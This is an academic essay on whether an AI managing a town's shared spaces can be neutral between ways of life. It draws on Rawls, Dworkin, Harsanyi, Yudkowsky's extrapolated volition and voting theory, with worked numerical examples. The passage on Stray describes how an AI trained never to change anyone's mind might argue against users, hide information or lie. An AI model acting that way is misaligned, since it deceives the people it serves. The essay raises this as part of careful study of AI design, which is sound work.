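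The phrase "equal effect" is therefore indeterminate on its own, but a fuller statement need not be. An example is "Compared with the booking program we would otherwise have bought, the AI must not, over ten years, make it much harder for any of these four groups to spend the day as they wish". This is definite enough that an AI could fail to meet it. But whoever writes it has chosen a baseline, a measure, a time span and a list of groups, and a different choice would often suit somebody else better.

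### Rawls on the impossibility of equal effects

Even if all of this is specified, equal effects may be unattainable. Dai and Xiao (2025) report in *Embracing Contradiction* that Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible and thought it futile to try to counteract the ways institutions such as schools bias the social climate.

Rawls's example is the schooling of children in sects that want to live apart from modern culture. He would require these children to learn about their constitutional rights, so that they know, for example, that leaving their faith is not a crime. The purpose is to prepare them for citizenship, not to teach them that an independent life is the best kind. He admitted that some of them might come to think so anyway, and said that we may have to accept such consequences, often with regret.

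Rawls also took up Isaiah Berlin's view that there is no social world without loss. Every society's institutions and culture do not suit some ways of life, including some that realise real values. Rawls imagines a religion that can survive only if it controls the state and practises effective intolerance. Under a just constitution it would die out, or linger among a few people. A state could protect it only by sacrificing everyone else's liberties.

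These points make exact equality of effect look hopeless for a state, which educates children and shapes almost everything around them. They are less decisive for something that does very little, such as a spelling checker. An AI that runs a town's square and its work rotas is closer to the state in this respect. Both points leave open whether a state or a machine could make its effects less unequal.

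Rawls accepted that a constitution under which some conceptions of the good die out may not deserve the word "neutral", given its connotations. He thought it more important whether the constitution is unjust to the people who hold those conceptions. He would call political liberalism unjustly biased if, for example, only individualistic ways of life could last under it and the conditions that led to this were themselves unjust. Whether the constitution is unjust is a sensible question, but answering it does not defend neutrality of effect, because the worshippers could agree that nobody had wronged them even as their way of life disappeared.

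### Basic liberties and the father who stays out

Patten objects that liberals do not compensate dull ways of life for the effects of the basic liberties. This objection concerns what liberals believe and does not show that equal effects are impossible. For example, a town with other priorities could subsidise its dullest clubs.

A liberal might reply that unequal effects matter, but freedom matters more. Patten could hardly object to the form of this reply, because he regards his own neutrality of treatment as a weighty reason that others can outweigh. But an outweighed reason usually still creates some obligation. A man who misses lunch with a friend because he had to drive a neighbour to hospital still owes the friend an explanation. Liberals do not seem to think they owe even an explanation to the followers of a dull way of life. Patten's argument is therefore strong against liberals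 who claim to believe in equal effects. The designers of an AI could still aim for equal effects if they are prepared to accept what they would have to give up.

Iwasa reports that neutrality in Raz's sense does not apply to acts that neither help nor hinder. Montefiore's example of a father who stays out of his children's quarrel is often taken to show that inaction cannot be neutral, but the weaker child's complaint is about fairness, not neutrality.

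A better argument against inaction is that staying out may be impossible. Ferdman (2017), in *From Inevitable Establishment to Mutual Exclusion*, argues that in some areas of policy, failing to decide is itself a way of establishing one conception of the good. A state can do without an official church, but it has to run its courts in some language, and its cities and suburbs must follow some pattern. Even a rule that every home must have two parking spaces promotes a way of living that depends on cars and separates home from work. If the town's AI refused to allocate the square, the traders would probably take it by arriving early with their vans.

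Ferdman also distinguishes languages, which can coexist in one territory, from uses of land, which exclude one another. Someone who loses out under a language policy can still speak their own language at home and pay for lessons, but someone who hates suburbs cannot build another kind of town alone. Ferdman's main target is neutral justification, but the distinction also matters for neutrality of effect, because where options exclude one another, helping one usually hinders the rest.

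The square is a milder case than a road or a wind farm because groups can take turns. Over a year, each of the three uses would get about 17 of the 52 days of rest. But equal turns do not help equally when one way of life needs regularity and another does not. Seventeen festivals a year might delight the musicians, while a congregation that believes God asks for a service every week would have the square for only a third of its services.

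The town could try to compensate for this with something else, which Patten's definition of neutrality of effect allows. But the wrong kind of compensation may be worth very little. Sadurski gives the example of a man who cannot become a priest because his state is militantly atheist, and who will hardly be satisfied by better sports facilities or more foreign travel. Sadurski concludes that the state should be neutral in the particular resources the man needs. Iwasa objects that a state that makes room for priests lets down the people who wanted an atheist community. They do lose something, but whether that loss should count depends on whether neutrality extends to conceptions that require other people to live differently. Patten would presumably say it does not.

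Neutrality of effect can also conflict with neutrality of aim. To keep its effects equal, an AI would have to notice which ways of life were declining and help them. If worship declined, the AI would try to help it succeed, which neutrality of aim forbids unless helping worship counts as merely a means to balance. An AI that ignored which ways of life were declining would avoid this problem, but its effects would probably be unequal. Raz made a similar point about governments in an interview that Iwasa quotes. He thought a state was unlikely to affect people's chances equally if it disregarded how its actions affected those chances.

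### Neutrality as a matter of degree

None of this rules out approximate neutrality. Dai and Xiao note that Raz thought full neutrality unattainable in practice but held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They compare neutrality with fairness in prediction. When a program predicts who will repay a loan, for example, three common definitions of fairness between groups of borrowers cannot all hold exactly unless the program predicts perfectly or the groups repay at the same rate. But in tests on 18 real-world datasets, Bell and colleagues, whose work Dai and Xiao cite, found many programs that were approximately fair by the conflicting definitions when they allowed small disparities.

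The comparison is encouraging, but only up to a point. Someone checking a loan program can look up who repaid, while checking an AI's effect on the day of rest requires estimating how many households in a town would have kept it without the AI.

Degrees do not solve the baseline problem either. One simple measure of how far an AI is from neutrality in its effect on popularity is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |x_i - b_i|$$

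where $x_i$ is the number of households that live in way $i$ with the AI, and $b_i$ is the number in the baseline. $D$ is the smallest number of households that would have to switch to restore the baseline, and $D = 0$ means no effect. Suppose that with the simpler booking program the four groups in the table would have 24, 11, 44 and 21 households after ten years. Compared with having neither program, $D$ is 8 for the AI and 1 for the booking program, which is therefore much closer to neutral. Compared with the town today, $D$ is 8 for the AI and 10 for the booking program, so the order reverses. Talk of degrees helps with the complaint that equal effect is unattainable, but it cannot tell anyone what to measure from.

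Most liberal philosophers have abandoned neutrality of effect and apply neutrality only to justifications. A minority still defend *consequential neutrality* because they think neutral reasons alone don't make a state neutral. Suppose a council makes twelve decisions about parking, noise and drainage, each for a good reason unconnected with religion, and all twelve happen to make life harder for the same congregation. The congregation has no grounds for complaint by the standard of neutral reasons, yet it seems that the council should have noticed the combined effect of its decisions.

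The most plausible version of consequential neutrality is probably a modest one that compares a policy with the available alternatives. It would consider how easy each way of life is to pursue, rather than how popular it is, and count a much heavier burden on one as a reason to choose another policy. For example, a council could change a few parking restrictions that burden believers without having to fund their places of worship. This version could also let the basic liberties take priority, though its defenders would have to explain why people whose way of life suffers as a result are owed nothing. It requires far less than equal impact, which *Neutrality, Political* describes as the more exacting reading of neutrality, and some who want equal impact would say that it gives up too much.

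### An AI that changes nobody's mind

An AI talks to people, so it can affect the popularity of a conception of the good much more directly than a parking rule can. A designer who wanted equal effects might therefore try to build an AI that never persuades anybody. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains how one could do this for voting and why it would be a mistake. The designer would let people talk to the system, measure how much their voting intentions changed, and adjust the system until they stopped changing. The resulting system would try to prevent people from changing their minds. It might argue against them, hide important information or lie, because its training would penalize any change of mind, whether the reasons for it were good or bad.

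Stray connects this with a problem that Amodei and colleagues raised in 2016 about robots and side effects. If designers penalise a robot for any change from the world's starting state, the robot will resist changes that have nothing to do with it, including those that other people make. The designers have in effect chosen today as the baseline. A town AI built this way would try to keep 45 households resting while ten of them were leaving for their own reasons.

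Using a baseline without the AI solves part of the problem, since the AI would not have to stop changes that were going to happen anyway. But it would still have to cancel its own influence. Suppose a trader asks it whether her scriptures allow her to work on the holy day, and the best answer would persuade her to close her stall. An AI that must not affect anybody's way of life could not give her that answer, or would have to talk her out of closing afterwards. It could instead persuade another household to start trading, which would keep the numbers equal but seems worse. So Stray's objection applies to any baseline on which the AI's honest answers would make a difference.

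AI systems can influence people's political views even when nobody has asked them to be persuasive. Stray describes an experiment in early 2024 in which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and others had people discuss politics with several language models. The researchers told the models to include their own "subjective thoughts", but did not tell them to persuade anyone. Afterwards, people of all political orientations were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The shift was up to two percentage points, which Stray points out is more than Donald Trump's winning margin in the popular vote that year.

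A two-point change in one person's probability of voting for somebody is small, but the same change across a country where most people get their news from such systems would be large. The instruction to share subjective thoughts probably made the models express opinions more readily than an assistant that declines to take sides. Much newer models have since replaced them, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that a system has no effect on opinion just because its designers did not want one. It is better evidence on this point than the political quizzes that researchers have given to language models, which tend to place the models on the libertarian left but measure the models' answers, not their effect on users.

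Stray says that the shift towards Biden does not by itself show that the models were biased. The change may have been legitimate or even desirable if the models gave people good arguments they had not heard before, but not if they left out important facts. Either case could produce the same two-point shift, so a measure of effect cannot distinguish them. Checking accuracy is not enough either, since a careful selection of true statements can mislead people. Stray prefers to judge an answer by whether people on each side think it represents their view fairly, which is closer to neutrality of treatment.

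Voting intention is also a poor guide to conceptions of the good. A worshipper and a trader can support the same candidate, and either could change their vote without changing how they spend the day of rest. To measure how an AI affects ways of life, researchers would have to ask people repeatedly, over years, what they think makes a life worth living and how hard it is to live that way. They would also have to compare people who had the AI with similar people who did not. The comparison would still miss some of the AI's effects, because people without it would live among neighbours who used it.

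## Whether a machine that satisfies preferences has a neutral aim

Designers who give up on equal effects can still try to give their machine a neutral aim. Satisfying people's preferences looks like a good candidate, because that aim does not refer to any way of life.

Arneson makes the best case for this view in *Neutrality and Utility*. He starts from religious tolerance, which forbids state policies that aim to favour one sect over another. A state that tried only to satisfy preferences as fully as possible could meet this standard, since it need not aim at the success of any one way of life. It would help worship or trade only as far as people wanted them.

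The AI in the town square fits this description, since it would close the weekly market if enough of the trading households took up religion and asked for quiet, whereas an AI built to promote trade would keep the market open and start advertising it.

A critic might reply that the town's AI does aim at the success of trade while the market is open, because satisfying a household's preference to live by trading means making that way of life easier. This is true, but the AI is trying to help every other household in the same sense. Some have to wait because the square cannot hold everyone at once. The AI is not trying to make them wait, just as a doctor who treats the worse injury first is not trying to make the other patient wait.

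Arneson's case depends on what he means by a preference. He takes preferences to involve a disposition to act, a desire and a judgment of value, and where these conflict he goes by the person's sincere judgment of what is best for themselves. So a smoker who buys a pack every day but sincerely thinks it would be best to quit prefers to quit. The philosopher Voorhoeve summarises Arneson's view of welfare as the satisfaction of a person's "ideally rational, self-regarding preferences". This view leaves out what people want for others and replaces what they want now with what they would want on reflection. Russell's definition is not limited to self-regarding preferences, so his machine serves preferences about the whole future of the world, including how the neighbours live.

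### Preferences about other people's lives

The main argument against a neutral aim is a dilemma:

1. Many people have preferences about how others should live, as well as about their own lives.
2. A machine that satisfies preferences either counts all of these or leaves some out.
3. If it counts them all, it will sometimes act in order to make a way of life fail, because somebody wants it to fail.
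4. If it leaves some out, its designers have to decide which, and in doing so they pass judgment on conceptions of the good.
5. Therefore either the machine's aim is not neutral or its designers' justification is not.

The first two premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends on the third and fourth.

Suppose a town of 95 residents can afford one new building. Forty residents want a sports hall and 45 want a prayer hall. The other 10 would use neither, but they dislike the people who would use the prayer hall and don't want them to get it. If the machine counts only what people want for themselves, the prayer hall wins by 45 to 40. If it also counts what people want for others, the sports hall wins by 50 to 45.

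The 10 hostile residents do not even have to feel very strongly. Let each future user of a building gain 1 unit of utility from it, and let each hostile resident gain $h$ units if the worshippers go without. The machine chooses the sports hall when

$$40 + 10h > 45,$$

which is true whenever $h$ is greater than 0.5.

The machine can deny the worshippers a prayer hall even when money is not short. Suppose the town can afford both buildings, and the money has no other use. Adding the prayer hall to the sports hall gains 45 units for the worshippers and takes $10h$ from the hostile residents. If $h$ is greater than 4.5, the machine leaves the prayer hall unbuilt so that the worshippers go without it, because that is what the hostile residents want. So one cannot defend the machine by saying that it is only trying to give people what they want and that the worshippers lose because money is short.

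The machine is formally neutral, as a defender could point out, because it has no built-in opposition to worship and would have thwarted the athletes instead if the 10 residents had disliked them. But a mercenary who would have fought for either side is still trying to defeat one of them once he has been paid. The third premise therefore seems right, at least for a machine that counts every preference.

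### Dworkin on the Nazi's preferences

In *Taking Rights Seriously*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people should have or do *external preferences*. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), he calls them "political" and "moral" preferences and asks what is wrong with counting them. His example is a majority who want to ban even the private use of pornography, partly because they disapprove of the people who use it. If the right policy is the one that satisfies the most preferences, it is hard to see how the minority could object.

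Dworkin thinks that utilitarianism is attractive only because it treats people as equals. It gives everyone's preferences the same weight, adjusting only for intensity. Nobody would accept a version whose rules counted the preferences of one woman, Sarah, twice. But suppose the rules are the usual ones, and many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If the calculation includes their wish, Sarah gets much more than she otherwise would, and the apparently neutral rules produce the kind of result that made the other version unacceptable.

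His other example is a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. A utilitarian can be neutral between poetry and push-pin, a simple game, because nothing in utilitarianism entitles the poet to more than the player. But a utilitarian cannot be neutral about the Nazi's preference. If everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, the Nazi's theory that Aryans' preferences deserve more is false, and officials should oppose it. They cannot also have a duty to satisfy his preference as energetically as any other.

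A utilitarian can reply that she counts the fact that the Nazi wants this without accepting that he is right. Dworkin answers that this distinction fails here because the Nazi's preference, unlike a taste for push-pin, competes with utilitarianism as an answer to the question of what people are entitled to.

This is not obviously a contradiction. If the Nazi won the count, a utilitarian could say that the count alone justified the victory, which the Nazi would deny. Dworkin also accepts that people can avoid the contradiction if they offer utilitarianism merely as a method that gives the Nazi and the utilitarian an equal say in choosing a constitution. Some AI designers might describe their machine in a similar way, as a method for deciding what to do that makes no claim about what people deserve. A moral error theorist would have to describe it this way, because they believe that the Nazi's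 theory and the utilitarian's are both false.

Dworkin's charge of inconsistency therefore holds against designers who count preferences equally because they believe people are equally entitled to have them satisfied. Other designers can avoid that charge, but they still face the problem of the unbuilt prayer hall, because whatever they believe about justice, their machine aims to ensure that the worshippers don't get one.

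H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that leaving out such preferences undercounts the people who have them. Dworkin replied that preferences are not like votes. Someone who uses their only vote to help Sarah has none left for themselves, but someone who reports an additional preference to a utilitarian computer keeps the full weight of all their others. Hart's objection is stronger in the case of the two halls. The hostile residents have no other preference about the buildings, so leaving this one out gives them no influence on the decision. They would still count fully in town decisions that affected their own lives, which seems to be enough.

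### Leaving some preferences out

The designers could prevent all this by excluding some preferences from the sum, as the economist John Harsanyi did in his preference-based form of utilitarianism. He held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is what that person wants, after correcting for false beliefs and careless reasoning. But he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they survived this correction. He thought that our duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help them hurt someone else out of malice. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count.

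Dworkin proposes a right not to be put at a disadvantage because other people think one's way of life ignoble or wrong. This right would exclude preferences based on sincere moral disapproval as well as those based on malice, which is much more than Russell excludes by saying that a right to life outweighs a religious demand to kill.

These filters can lead to different buildings. In the table, the 10 residents oppose the prayer hall for three different reasons.

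| Why the 10 oppose the prayer hall | No filter | Only killing ruled out | Harsanyi's filter | Dworkin's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They hate the worshippers | A, 50–45 | A, 50–45 | B, 45–40 | B, 45–40 |
| They believe this worship endangers the worshippers' souls | A, 50–45 | A, 50–45 | A, 50–45 | B, 45–40 |
| They live next door and want a quiet street | A, 50–45 | A, 50–45 | A, 50–45 | A, 50–45 |

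The residents who fear for the worshippers' souls mean well, so Harsanyi has no obvious reason to exclude their preferences. He had no general rule for such cases. He thought a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion.

Russell's word "outweighs" is also ambiguous. If the right to life is only a very strong preference in the sum, enough zealots can outweigh it. If the victim would lose 10,000 units and each zealot would gain 1, 10,001 zealots are enough. A right that holds whatever the total has to be a limit on what the machine may do. By setting that limit, the designers put at least one value into the machine themselves, though nearly everyone shares it.

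Defenders of filters can reply that a filter protects people without ranking their lives. A landlord who forbids tenants to enter one another's flats is not judging how they live. Dworkin similarly argues that a utilitarian can give the push-pin player and the poet equal claims without believing that their lives are equally good. Designers who refuse to count the zealot's wish to kill deny that anyone has a claim to another person's life, but they need not say whether his religion is otherwise a good way to live.

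This reply works well for killing. The designers' reason for the limit is that everybody has an equal claim to stay alive, which is a judgment about persons. By Patten's definition, the limit is neutral in justification, as a ban on slavery is. It is harder on a religion that demands killing than on one that doesn't, but that unequal effect doesn't make its justification any less neutral.

It works less well when Dworkin's filter is applied to the day of rest. Suppose that 4 of the 10 units each worshipping household in the square had at stake were for its own quiet, and 6 were for living in a town that keeps the holy day. The traders' 10 units were all for their own trading. If the filter removes the worshippers' 6 units as a preference about other people, the total for the 30 worshipping households falls from 300 units to 120, while the 50 trading households still have 500. The designers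 have classified the town's observance as other people's business, without calling worship inferior, but these households believe that it is part of their own life with God. A believer who thinks religion is a private matter loses nothing. This classification is hard to defend without some view of what a religious life properly includes.

Dworkin discusses people who object to pornographic displays on their way to the grocer. Some may simply dislike the sight, or want to bring up their children with different attitudes to sex, while others condemn people who buy pornography. Most people's motives are probably mixed, and Dworkin doubts that even perfect information could separate them. Ignoring all the objections would be unfair to people whose own lives the displays affect, so he would allow a restriction if it does no serious damage, even in the view of the people it restricts. A town could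 confine pornography shops to certain districts if customers had to travel no further than people do for stereo equipment or second-hand books.

By this standard, the town could move its traders a few streets away on the day of rest if they would do nearly as well there. This is a sensible compromise, but somebody has to decide what counts as serious damage. An AI that applied this standard would be following a theory of fair treatment, not just adding up what people want.

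The dilemma's fourth premise is therefore too strong, since a rule against killing need not depend on a judgment about anybody's conception of the good. But a rule that narrow still lets 10 residents block the prayer hall. The filters that would stop them regardless of motive depend on a view of which parts of life are a person's own concern, and people with different conceptions of the good disagree about that.

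### What people would want if they knew more

The designers might not need a filter if hostile preferences disappeared when people thought more carefully. Arneson relies on reflection when he appeals to ideally rational preferences, but he recognises that this has limits. In a note on heroin, he considers the argument that a state may ban the drug because addicts can't keep a regular job. He thinks someone who measures welfare by preferences could accept this argument only by assuming that nobody in modern society would, on reflection, choose a life that made steady work impossible. Even if a particular person would not choose such a life, a general ban would raise further questions of fairness.

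In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious kind of idealisation to specify what a superintelligent AI should be built to do. He uses "volition" for what a person wants in a deeper sense than what they ask for. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want under four idealising conditions, so far as the results agree. Yudkowsky does not say which conceptions of the good each condition would favour, but some tendencies are easy to predict.

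| Condition | Yudkowsky's illustration | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| We knew more | Fred would ask for the box with the diamond | Ways of life that rest on true beliefs | Ways of life that rest on false beliefs, or that prize faith without evidence |
| We thought faster | Someone with an extra week to think would find a simpler way to reach a banana | Ways of life that survive long argument | Ways of life that prize obedience or spontaneity |
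| We were more the people we wished we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing | Ideals that people hold but fail to live up to | Habits that people keep but would like to lose |
| We had grown up farther together | The AI should not imagine each person making decisions alone in a padded cell | Ways of life that spread through contact | Ways of life that depend on separation |

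A monk may believe that he should obey his abbot even when his own reasoning leads him to disagree. A machine that works out what he would want after thinking faster and longer treats his reasoning as a better guide than his abbot. A sect that lives apart from the modern world may not want to know what its members would believe if they had grown up with everybody else. The wish to be a better person seems the fairest of the conditions, because each person supplies their own ideal, though it makes little difference to people who are content as they are.

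Yudkowsky adds that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would weigh those wishes by strength and clarity, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing about a specific result, so these rules favour people who want to be left alone over those who want everyone to live in a particular way. Later in the same text, Yudkowsky doubts whether such rules belong in the AI's starting design.

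Idealisation deals with some hostile preferences without a filter. Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, because Fred would reject the killing by his own standards if he hated Steve less, so the designers do not have to call his wish antisocial. In the two-hall case, if 5 of the 10 hostile residents dropped their objection on reflection, the count would be tied at 45, and if 6 did, the prayer hall would win by 45 to 44. But residents who oppose the hall for the sake of the worshippers' souls might become more certain on reflection. The outcome would depend on a prediction about what they would come to think, which no one could easily check.

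Yudkowsky argues that people of opposed creeds could accept his proposal. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who could build a superintelligence but fear that their own mistakes might ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building one. He would never agree to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that they would be willing to follow themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to work out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and so on, rather than trust his present opinions. They would also tell him to include everyone in the world, because they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims.

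The terrorists might still worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim. Yudkowsky suggests that they would then advise extrapolating further, until they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam. An atheist can accept the same procedure, expecting everyone to become an atheist. Each side agrees because it is sure of winning, as two people in a lawsuit might agree on a judge. Such an agreement would be valuable, especially if the alternative was a fight over who controls the AI. But it doesn't show that the procedure treats their beliefs equally, since at least one side has agreed because of a false prediction.

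The argument also depends on the programmers' caution. Yudkowsky leaves out people who merely want to rule the world and people who do not fear that they might be wrong, and he says he doesn't know whether the remaining groups would have anything to fight over. A believer who thinks that human reason is corrupt and that only revelation corrects it could be humble about their own intelligence and still reject the proposal. On that view, making people think faster might lead them further astray.

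An AI that followed extrapolated volition could still have a neutral aim, since its objective would not name any way of life. The designers' reasons are less clearly neutral. Yudkowsky wants to avoid giving programmers special power over everyone else, which is a reason about persons rather than ways of life. But he also wants the AI to allow for moral growth. He thinks humanity's moral ideas have greatly improved over the last few thousand years, citing the end of segregated buses. One can welcome the end of segregation without ranking ways of life, but a traditionalist who thinks morality has mostly declined would not share his confidence in extrapolating it.

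Yudkowsky accepts that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He hopes that people's extrapolated wishes could change the procedure, including the idealising conditions. This would reduce the programmers' influence but not remove it, because someone has to write the first version to find out what people would want changed. Yudkowsky allows that different first versions might lead to different final ones.

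### Convictions recorded as preferences

A believer may object to having her belief treated as a preference at all. She thinks that the day of rest is holy because God commanded it, and that it would still be holy if nobody wanted to keep it. The machine records that she prefers a quiet square and her neighbour prefers a market, each with a strength of 10.

This view of value is not limited to religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes perfectionists as holding that a good thing is not good because people desire it, or would desire it under suitable conditions. A shopkeeper who believes that hard work is good, whether or not anybody likes it, can therefore make the believer's complaint too. The record best fits people who want something without claiming that it has value beyond their wanting it. If the neighbour only enjoys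 markets, "prefers a market, 10" leaves out nothing that he thinks important. If he stops enjoying them, he will agree that the machine should stop counting the preference, whereas the believer does not think that the day would become less holy if she lost her faith.

Arneson wrote that the view he was defending is in one sense "obviously non-neutral", because it identifies the good with the fulfilment of preferences. *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously* (1996) quotes this remark but warns against reading too much into it, since Arneson was not trying to say what the word "good" means. This seems fair. Still, designers contradict the believer about the nature of value if they say that satisfying preferences is what is good, but not if they say only that this is how their machine will decide.

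Those who take the second position can say that any shared measure leaves something out. A court can award money for a lost hand without implying that a hand is the same sort of thing as money. An election gives a vote cast after months of prayer the same weight as one cast on a whim. To weight the believer's conviction by its truth, the designers of the town's AI would first have to decide whether it was true, and her neighbours would hardly regard that as more neutral. Yudkowsky defends this position bluntly. He says that people's moral beliefs go into the extrapolation along with everything else they care about, and he dismisses arguments for making one morality the whole of the law when a million others might be argued for. He adds that if some chain of moral reasoning would convince any open-minded person, the extrapolation should find it. This will not reassure a believer who thinks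 that people can hear the truth with an open mind and still reject it.

Counting secular convictions as preferences also leaves out the reasons for them. Hart asked whether Dworkin would also have excluded the preferences of the liberals who helped repeal England's laws against homosexual relationships in 1967. Dworkin replied that those liberals argued that the laws were unjust, not that their own views were popular. The case for repeal would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it. A machine that counted preferences would have treated the liberals' convictions "simply as data", to be balanced against the convictions of people who wanted to keep the laws. Dworkin thinks the liberals would probably have lost such a count.

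The common-price defence is therefore sound but limited. The machine treats the believer no worse than it treats the shopkeeper or the liberal reformer, since it turns the convictions of all three into numbers. It suits people with convictions less well than people with tastes, but every alternative that avoids this would require someone to judge which convictions are true.

Preferences can also be a poor guide to how much a duty matters to someone, a problem that not all measures share. Suppose the believer finds services dull and would rather sleep late, but goes every week because she thinks she must. A machine that learns from her reluctance and complaints may rate her preference for a quiet square as slight, while correctly rating her neighbour's love of the market as strong. Arneson's criterion may not help, because she may believe that keeping the day is right without believing that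 it is best for her. If the machine scores her preference at 3 and her neighbour's at 10, it treats her conviction worse than his taste, and the general need for a shared measure does not excuse this.

The designers could ask people how much something matters to them as well as how much they want it. The believer might then say that keeping the day matters more than anything else in her life, and the machine might raise her 3 to 10 or higher. But the machine would still add her number to everyone else's, so enough people who moderately enjoy markets could outweigh it.

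Arneson later gave up the idea that welfare consists in satisfied preferences. In *Description of Research*, he explains that he came to favour a list of things that are good for anyone to have, which is thought to include enjoyment, achievement, knowledge, love and friendship. He also denies that treating people fairly means promoting their welfare as measured by preferences. The believer would agree with him that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them, though she would probably add God to the list.

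## Neutrality in voting theory and what it leaves undecided

Suppose the town has settled which preferences should count, and each of its 100 households has ranked the possible uses of the square. The AI still needs a rule for turning the 100 rankings into one decision. Voting theorists test such rules against conditions such as formal neutrality, which requires that relabelling the options in every ranking relabels the result in the same way.

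Theorists usually pair neutrality with *anonymity*, which requires that the result stay the same if any two voters exchange ballots. A rule can satisfy either condition without the other. Giving the mayor's household two votes violates only anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority to replace a quiet square with a market violates only neutrality, because it favours the square no matter who votes for it. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, reports that theorists widely regard both conditions as minimal demands of fairness.

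### Two options and an even split

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when there are only two options, majority rule is the only anonymous and neutral rule, among rules that may declare a tie, that also satisfies a third condition. This condition, positive responsiveness, requires that if an option is tied or winning and a voter moves towards it, it wins outright.

Most of the proof concerns an even split between two options, where no rule can be anonymous, neutral and decisive. Suppose 50 households want rest, 50 want the market, and the rule picks rest. If we swap the two labels on every ballot, neutrality requires the rule to pick the market. But there are still 50 ballots for each option, only from different households, so anonymity requires the rule to pick rest again. It cannot do both, and the same argument applies if it first picks the market.

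The rule must therefore declare a tie at 50 to 50. If one household switches from rest to the market, positive responsiveness makes the market win 51 to 49, and the market keeps winning as more households switch to it. The same is true of rest, by neutrality. This proves May's theorem for a town of 100 households that all state a preference.

An AI that runs the square cannot stop at declaring a tie. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) point out in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that any way of handling a situation leads to some outcome, so the AI needs a tie-breaker. Xia describes two common ones. Choosing whichever tied option is higher on a fixed list breaks neutrality, and following a particular voter's ranking breaks anonymity. The AI could also toss a coin, which gives both sides an equal chance, but then the ballots no longer determine the result. For a weekly decision,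 it could alternate between the options.

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out when the same problem arises for $n$ voters who each rank $m$ options without ties. Xia reports his result that anonymity, neutrality and decisiveness are incompatible if and only if $m$ is a sum of divisors of $n$ that are greater than 1. The sum can repeat a divisor or consist of just one.

With 100 households the problem arises for two options, because 2 divides 100, and for any number from four upwards, since 4 = 2 + 2, 5 = 5, 6 = 2 + 2 + 2, 7 = 5 + 2 and so on. It does not arise for three, because 3 does not divide 100 and 2 leaves a remainder of 1. But if one household moved away, three options would be a problem too. The remaining 99 could split into three groups of 33 that rank the options like this:

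- rest, festival, market
- festival, market, rest
- market, rest, festival

Replacing rest with festival, festival with market and market with rest on every ballot leaves the set of ballots unchanged, so the rule gives no basis for picking one of the three.

Even where a suitable rule exists, it may be a bad one. Suppose 50 of the 100 households rank rest first, the market second and the festival last, and the other 50 swap rest and the market. Rest and the market are symmetrical here, so a decisive rule can pick neither and has to pick the festival, which everybody ranks last. A sensible town would also insist that the AI never choose an option when everyone prefers the same alternative. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) shows that no suitable rule meets this further demand for most numbers of voters and options. One does exist for a town of 101 households with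 three options, because 101 is prime.

This is a small problem in practice. If each household is equally likely to want rest or the market, an exact tie occurs about 8 per cent of the time with 100 households and less than 0.1 per cent of the time with a million. The theorem still shows that an AI that must choose one action cannot treat all voters and all options symmetrically in every case.

### Three options and three winners

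With three options, neutrality leaves more undecided. Suppose the households rank the uses of the square as follows.

| Households | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Rest | Festival | Market |
| 35 | Market | Festival | Rest |
| 20 | Festival | Market | Rest |

*Plurality* counts only first places, so rest wins with 45, against 35 for the market and 20 for the festival. The *Borda count* gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. The festival wins with 45 + 35 + 2 × 20 = 120 points, while rest gets 2 × 45 = 90 and the market gets 2 × 35 + 20 = 90. A third rule eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. This eliminates the festival and moves its 20 votes to the market, which then beats rest by 55 to 45.

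All three rules are anonymous and formally neutral, yet each picks a different winner. Someone who knew the rankings in advance could get any of the three results by choosing the right rule, so a rule can be formally neutral without having a neutral justification.

Many theorists think that an option that beats each rival head to head should win, which is one reason to prefer some voting rules to others. The festival would beat rest by 55 to 45 and the market by 65 to 35, and this seems a good reason to hold the festival. But this argument favors an option most people can live with over one that 45 households want most, and a person could reasonably think such devotion deserves more weight. Sometimes, also, no option beats every rival. Among the 99 households above, rest beats the festival, the festival beats the market and the market beats rest, each by 66 to 33.

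The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. He showed that the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) explains that the impossibility disappears if the rule can also compare different people's gains and losses, using information that rankings don't contain but utilities might.

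### Adding up utilities

Suppose the AI estimates that the households value the three uses as follows.

| Households | Rest | Festival | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total for the town** | **450** | **535** | **450** |

The festival wins with 535. Doubling the numbers for the 45 households in the first row means that each values rest at 20 and the festival at 4. Rest then wins with 900, against 625 for the festival and 450 for the market.

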